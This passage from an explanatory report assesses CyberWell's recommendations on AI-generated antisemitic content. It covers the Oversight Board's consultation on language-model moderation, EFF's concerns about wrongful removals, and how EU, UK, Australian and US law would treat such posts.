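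Satire poses the same difficulty, since a comedian who mocks antisemites may repeat their claims in exaggerated form. Becker and colleagues warn that sorting posts into only "antisemitic" and "not antisemitic" tends to misclassify satire, counter-speech and even ordinary mentions of Jews. A third category for doubtful cases helps only if the platform has people who can review them.

CyberWell's removal rates don't measure wrongful removals, much as the ADL's test of generators didn't include harmless requests. To tell good moderation from indiscriminate deletion, CyberWell would also need to collect legitimate posts on the same subjects and measure what share of them platforms removed.

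### The Oversight Board's consultation

These questions became more urgent in March 2026, when Meta announced that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. On 1 October, the Oversight Board asked for public comments on the subject in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board's research is meant to produce guidance for all companies that use language models for moderation, and is not limited to Meta or to a single disputed post.

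The Oversight Board expects newer automated moderation systems to reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, and expose human reviewers to less disturbing material. It also lists risks, including bias, invented information, and poor understanding of sarcasm, humour and coded language. It asked for comments on how these systems compare with older ones, how well they handle images, sound and smaller languages, and how to prevent bias. It also asked when they should pass a case to a person, what users should be told, and how outsiders can audit the results.

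In its comment, CyberWell accepts that language models could enforce rules at a larger scale and leave people more time for difficult cases. It asks platforms to treat accounts with large followings consistently, which it says they do not always do. Software that reads only a reply, without its context, could also mistake antisemitism for nonsense or a harmless joke. The Jerusalem Post describes an example from the comment in which users replied to a news post about the Washington murders. Some praised Hitler using a nickname for him, and others wrote "promised 3,000 years ago".

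In a news release on 21 October, CyberWell summarised its five proposals:

1. Work with subject experts on training and testing, using real examples that people have classified.
2. Moderate every part of a platform, including comments, usernames, images, video and audio.
3. Test accuracy in different languages, with attention to dialect, slang, irony and coded words.
4. Send complex cases to human reviewers, especially after violent attacks.
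5. Publish regular figures on performance, errors and appeals, and explain removals to users more clearly.

The second and third proposals follow from the examples. In one example, an Arabic-language account praised an attacker and put dots between letters to avoid detection. But a collection of posts that existing software missed doesn't show how a newer language model would handle them. The fifth proposal could help most to find that out, if platforms report wrongful removals as well as missed violations.

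The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, puts more weight on wrongful removal. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* quotes a 2025 declaration by human rights representatives of the United Nations and three regional organisations, who warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship". In a companion piece from July 2026, EFF quotes the principle that companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. A classifier with the error rates in the calculation above would not meet that standard for removing posts on its own, though it could still help select posts for human review.

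EFF wrote this before the Board's call, but it had also raised the problem with the Board directly. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (2026) describes a comment EFF submitted in a separate case, about an Instagram post on prescription drugs during pregnancy. EFF had collected accounts from people who said platforms had censored health information, and Meta stood out among the companies they named. The subject is different, but the mechanism could be similar if software reacts to a drug's name as Perspective reacted to the word "Jew".

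CyberWell and EFF both want companies to explain their decisions to users. They differ mainly over how certain software should be before it removes a post without a person's approval. The required certainty could depend on the type of content, since copies of a song that a moderator has already judged carry less risk of a mistake than a new joke with several possible readings.

The Board plans to draw on the public comments and on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It has promised a report, but its announcement gives no publication date.

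## What did the report recommend, and what does the law already require?

CyberWell ends its report with six recommendations for platforms, three for AI companies and four for governments. The third column of the table gives an assessment of how well the report's evidence supports each one.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Support in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | State that the rules on hate, harassment and violence apply equally to AI-generated posts | Weak: TikTok, the model, removed AI posts at its usual rate |
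| Platforms | Detect antisemitic themes in video, audio, images and comments | Good: examples in every format |
| Platforms | Limit the recommendation of violent and hateful AI posts | Partial: large audiences, but no test of what drew them |
| Platforms | Find re-uploads and copies on other accounts | Partial: one widely copied song, one recurring watermark |
| Platforms | Train moderators to recognise coded antisemitism | Good: most surviving posts were implicit |
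| Platforms | Stop disclaimers such as "#satire" from shielding a post | Partial: examples, but no comparison of removal rates |
| AI companies | Define harmful content and name the protected groups | Weak: Suno did so, and its tool produced the Tel Aviv song |
| AI companies | Test models for hateful output with experts on extremism | Good: the posts show that safeguards failed |
| AI companies | Disclose how safeguards work and how well | General argument |
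| Governments | Require disclosure, audits and access for researchers | General argument |
| Governments | Coordinate the regulation of AI and of platforms | General argument, from an incomplete survey of the law |
| Governments | Address young people's exposure in legislation | General argument: no data on age |
| Governments | Require standard methods of identifying AI-generated media | Weak: the report itself doubts that labels stop hate |

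The recommendations for governments have the least evidence to support them, because the 307 posts are evidence about platforms and AI generators, and none shows a regulator failing to act.

CyberWell wants platforms to hold back the distribution of suspicious posts while a decision is pending, which goes beyond what most of them promise now. A platform could keep a doubtful video out of its recommended feed until a moderator has seen it, and release it if it turns out to be harmless. Delaying a harmless post does less harm than wrongly removing it, but a post about breaking news may have lost its audience by the time it is released.

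### Do governments regulate AI and social media separately?

CyberWell argues that national strategies often treat AI developers and platforms "as separate domains". It discusses the European Union's AI Act, Australia's National AI Plan and the US AI Action Plan. The description fits those documents fairly well, but they are mostly about AI. CyberWell does not name the EU's Digital Services Act or the UK's Online Safety Act, the laws that deal most directly with hateful posts in those places.

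The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It does not define hate speech, and treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member country. An EU decision from 2008 requires members to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against racial and religious groups. The same decision also covers denying or grossly trivialising the Holocaust in a way likely to incite violence or hatred.

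Under the Act, anyone can report a post as illegal, and the platform must decide on the report promptly and give reasons to a user whose post it restricts. A platform is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about. Once a report makes the illegality clear, the platform can lose that protection unless it acts quickly. The Act sets no deadline in hours, and it forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

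Under this law, platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, which are bodies that a national regulator has found to be expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. Only organisations established in an EU country can apply, so CyberWell could not apply from Tel Aviv.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including all five in CyberWell's dataset, have further duties. Every year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or to minors. The assessment must cover their recommendation systems. They must then reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The countermeasures listed in the Act include prominently marking realistic fake images, audio and video. A separate article requires any platform open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.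 The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

European law on online platforms has covered AI-generated posts since 2022. In January 2026, four months before CyberWell published its report, the European Commission opened an investigation under this law into X's deployment of Grok, after people used the tool to make sexualised images of real people.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lists priority offences, including stirring up racial hatred. Platforms must assess the risk of such content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove illegal posts swiftly once they know about them. The Act's definition of user content explicitly includes what a user makes with software or an automated tool. The Act creates no trusted flagger status for groups that report hate speech. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal content,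 including abuse aimed at people because of their race or religion. This duty may matter more for the posts in CyberWell's report than the criminal law, since many of them would be legal in Britain. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The EU has since linked its two laws more closely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Commission supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms. When it does, it starts from the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the Digital Services Act. This could cover Grok inside X, but not a standalone generator.

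CyberWell is right that a gap remains, because none of these laws expressly requires a stand-alone generator to refuse a request for an antisemitic cartoon. The Omnibus shows what such a duty might look like. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. AI companies already use most of the safeguards it suggests.

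EU lawmakers defended this restriction on free expression as narrowly tailored, and for intimate images they limited the ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people. A ban on hateful output would be much harder to keep narrow, because identifying a stereotype usually takes more context than identifying nudity.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Those who use the generators, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as content resembling real people, places or events that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

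These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The law firm Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the posts in CyberWell's dataset would not need a visible label under Article 50. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who makes a meme for fun has no duty to disclose it. A cartoon squirrel also does not count as a deepfake. For evidently satirical or fictional works, the Act's text as published by the European Commission requires creators only to disclose the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The fabricated picture of the Bondi Beach survivor would meet the definition of a deepfake, but its maker would have to disclose it only if they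 acted professionally.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. One part covers marking by providers and the other labelling by deployers. Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to show compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate.

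### Australia after Bondi Beach

Australia set up its Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, a public inquiry, after the attack at Bondi Beach. J-Wire's *Royal Commission to examine online hate and media antisemitism* (2026) announced hearings in Sydney for late June. By August, the inquiry had made the social media companies explain their moderation, though experts told SBS that the full picture was still unknown (*Whose responsibility is it to prevent hateful content on social media?*, 2026).

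CyberWell's submission makes nine recommendations, the first of which goes much further than anything in its AI report. It asks the government to write the IHRA definition into Australia's Online Safety Codes and Standards, and to penalise platforms that fail to deal adequately with content the definition covers, including scapegoating and the claim that Jews stage attacks on themselves. The IHRA adopted the definition as a non-binding text, but under this proposal a regulator could fine companies on the basis of it. Kenneth Stern has spent years opposing a similar use of the definition.

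Other proposals in the submission are easier to defend. CyberWell asks for quarterly figures on how many antisemitic posts platforms detect, remove and restrict, and how long they take to act. Its own AI report doesn't give removal times. CyberWell also wants platforms to close comments under foreign news reports of violent antisemitic attacks if nobody can moderate them properly. Australia's High Court ruled in 2021 that media companies can be liable as publishers of comments on their Facebook pages. CyberWell says moderation has since improved at Australian outlets but not consistently at foreign ones.

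The submission also gives a figure missing from the AI report. Calls for violence against Jews, or justifications of it, made up 15.7% of the antisemitic posts CyberWell analysed in 2025, compared with 5.1% in the eleven months before 7 October 2023. The share in the AI dataset, 33.2%, is about 2.1 times the 2025 share (by calculation).

CyberWell says the existing codes are too general to cover newer forms of antisemitism. Australia's online safety regulator can order the removal of serious abuse aimed at a particular adult, and of extreme material such as terrorist propaganda, but a cartoon about Jews in general will usually fall outside these powers. The Racial Discrimination Act covers public attacks on a group, with exceptions for art and debate in good faith. In 2025 the Federal Court used it to order a Sydney preacher to take down antisemitic lectures. But somebody has to sue the speaker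 first, which is slow, and a video may reach its audience in a day.

Australia has moved faster on minors. Since 10 December 2025, it has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. This reduces children's exposure to recommended videos of every kind, although they can still watch some posts without logging in.

The inquiry also commissioned expert evidence from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). ISD's *Online antisemitism and digital regulation* (2026) describes antisemitism both in extremist movements and in the political mainstream, where it appears as conspiracy theories, hatred aimed at individuals and social exclusion. Rules aimed only at extremist organisations would miss mainstream antisemitism, which probably includes many of the jokes in CyberWell's dataset. The government set a deadline of 14 December 2026, the first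 anniversary of the attack, for the inquiry's final report, which had not appeared by early December.

### Why American law requires so little

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most hateful speech from government punishment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that states can punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. States can also punish real threats. A video that celebrates a past attack on Jews usually falls under neither exception, so Congress could not simply order platforms to remove such videos.

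A separate law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, generally bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects platforms that remove objectionable posts in good faith. Repealing it would not create a duty to remove lawful posts, though critics often blame it for the hate that stays online. Repeal would mainly expose platforms to lawsuits over content that is already unlawful, such as defamation.

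Section 230 may not protect a company whose own AI tool generates an unlawful video, because the law covers information provided by somebody else. This could matter for X and Google, which are tied to both a platform and a generator. Even without that protection, a company would not be liable for a Holocaust joke that breaks no law.

Even disclosure rules can conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that a California law was probably unconstitutional in requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech. CyberWell's call for mandatory transparency would therefore be harder to carry out in the United States than in Europe. Congress has had more freedom to regulate content that the law can define narrowly. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within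 48 hours of a valid request. The act is another exception to the claim that governments treat AI and platforms separately.

### One trailer in three countries

Suppose a user in each of three countries reports the TikTok trailer that shows a playful cartoon Hitler killing people and advertises poison gas as merchandise.

The trailer could well be illegal in Germany. Section 130 of the criminal code forbids publicly approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. The trailer presents the killing as fun, which a court could treat as approval. A charge of playing it down would be harder to prove. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned one such conviction because the lower courts had not shown that the man's statements threatened the public peace. If the trailer shows a swastika, a separate ban on Nazi symbols could apply, with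 exceptions for art and education.

Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok would have to assess the trailer after a clear report and, if it is illegal, remove it or block it in Germany. The uploader would receive the reasons for that decision and could appeal. If TikTok left the trailer up, the person who reported it could challenge the decision.

Britain has no specific offence of denying or mocking the Holocaust. TikTok would have to remove the trailer if it had reasonable grounds to infer that the maker was committing the offence of stirring up racial hatred. That offence requires threatening, abusive or insulting material that is either intended or likely to stir up such hatred. In 2018 a British court convicted a blogger over songs that ridiculed Holocaust survivors, but it did so under a law against grossly offensive messages, which is not one of the Online Safety Act's priority offences.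 TikTok accepts users from the age of 13, so it might have to keep the trailer away from children even if adults could legally watch it.

In the United States, TikTok would have no legal duty to act, because the trailer does not threaten anyone in particular or call for an imminent crime. TikTok could still remove it under its own rules, which forbid Holocaust denial and hateful attacks in all three countries. The legal differences between the countries matter only when a platform misses the trailer or decides to keep it.

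### The free-expression objection

Critics of wider removal worry most about incentives. If a regulator can fine a platform for leaving up an illegal post but rarely for removing a legal one, the platform's safest choice in a doubtful case is to delete. A moderator may have only seconds to decide whether a cartoon mocks Jews or antisemites. Wrongly removing it does little harm to the platform but deprives the cartoonist of an audience.

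The objection is stronger for posts about Israel, where the definition of antisemitism is disputed. Comparing Israel to apartheid South Africa may be wrong or unfair, but a rule backed by fines could lead platforms to remove the comparison without considering whether it expresses hatred of Jews. A later government could also use the same enforcement powers against other opinions.

One reply is that leaving hatred up silences people too. A Jewish user who finds jokes about gas chambers under every post may stop posting, and removal statistics would not include that loss. In her November interview with The Jerusalem Post, Cohen Montemayor said that repeated exposure to such hatred, and to lies about the war, can "produce internalized shame amongst Jews". She gave no data for this claim, but it is plausible.

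Another reply is X's distinction between speech and reach, since nobody has a right to appear in millions of strangers' feeds. This argument is weaker when a few companies control most of the audience.

The objection has little force against finding copies of a song that celebrates the deaths of Jews, or against teaching moderators what a juice box emoji means, but it is strong against CyberWell's Australian proposal to attach penalties to a disputed definition. The Digital Services Act partly answers the objection by requiring platforms to respect fundamental rights when they apply their own rules and by letting users contest decisions. None of the thirteen recommendations covers counting wrongful removals or improving appeals, although CyberWell's October comment to the Oversight Board partly addressed this.

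### What has changed since May 2026?

The most progress has been on standard marks for AI-generated media. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories of the code of practice, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. TikTok, X, xAI and Suno were not on the list, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs.

Google and Meta connect the code to work they had already begun. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships with other AI developers, including OpenAI and ElevenLabs. If these partnerships lead to shared detectors, they could ease the problem that a detector for one company's watermark misses another's. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a research demonstration of a tool that helps people tell whether an image came from Meta's own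 AI, a much narrower task than recognising AI images in general.

The EU adopted the duty to mark AI-generated content in 2024, so it can't be credited to CyberWell's 2026 report. Neither can the proposal to link AI and platform supervision more closely. The proposal fits CyberWell's call for coordination, but according to the EU, its data protection authorities had already given their opinion on it in January 2026.

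Companies have made less visible progress on the recommendations that deal with hatred itself. TikTok's announced changes mainly concern AI transparency, spam and parental control, and OpenAI's summary of its November policy update lists no new wording on hate. Cohen Montemayor seems to think detection is still a problem; she told The Jerusalem Post that AI-generated antisemitism would "exhaust" moderation systems trained on material made by people. She also called for digital literacy lessons in schools and for parents to talk to their children early about what they will see online, neither of which is among the thirteen recommendations.
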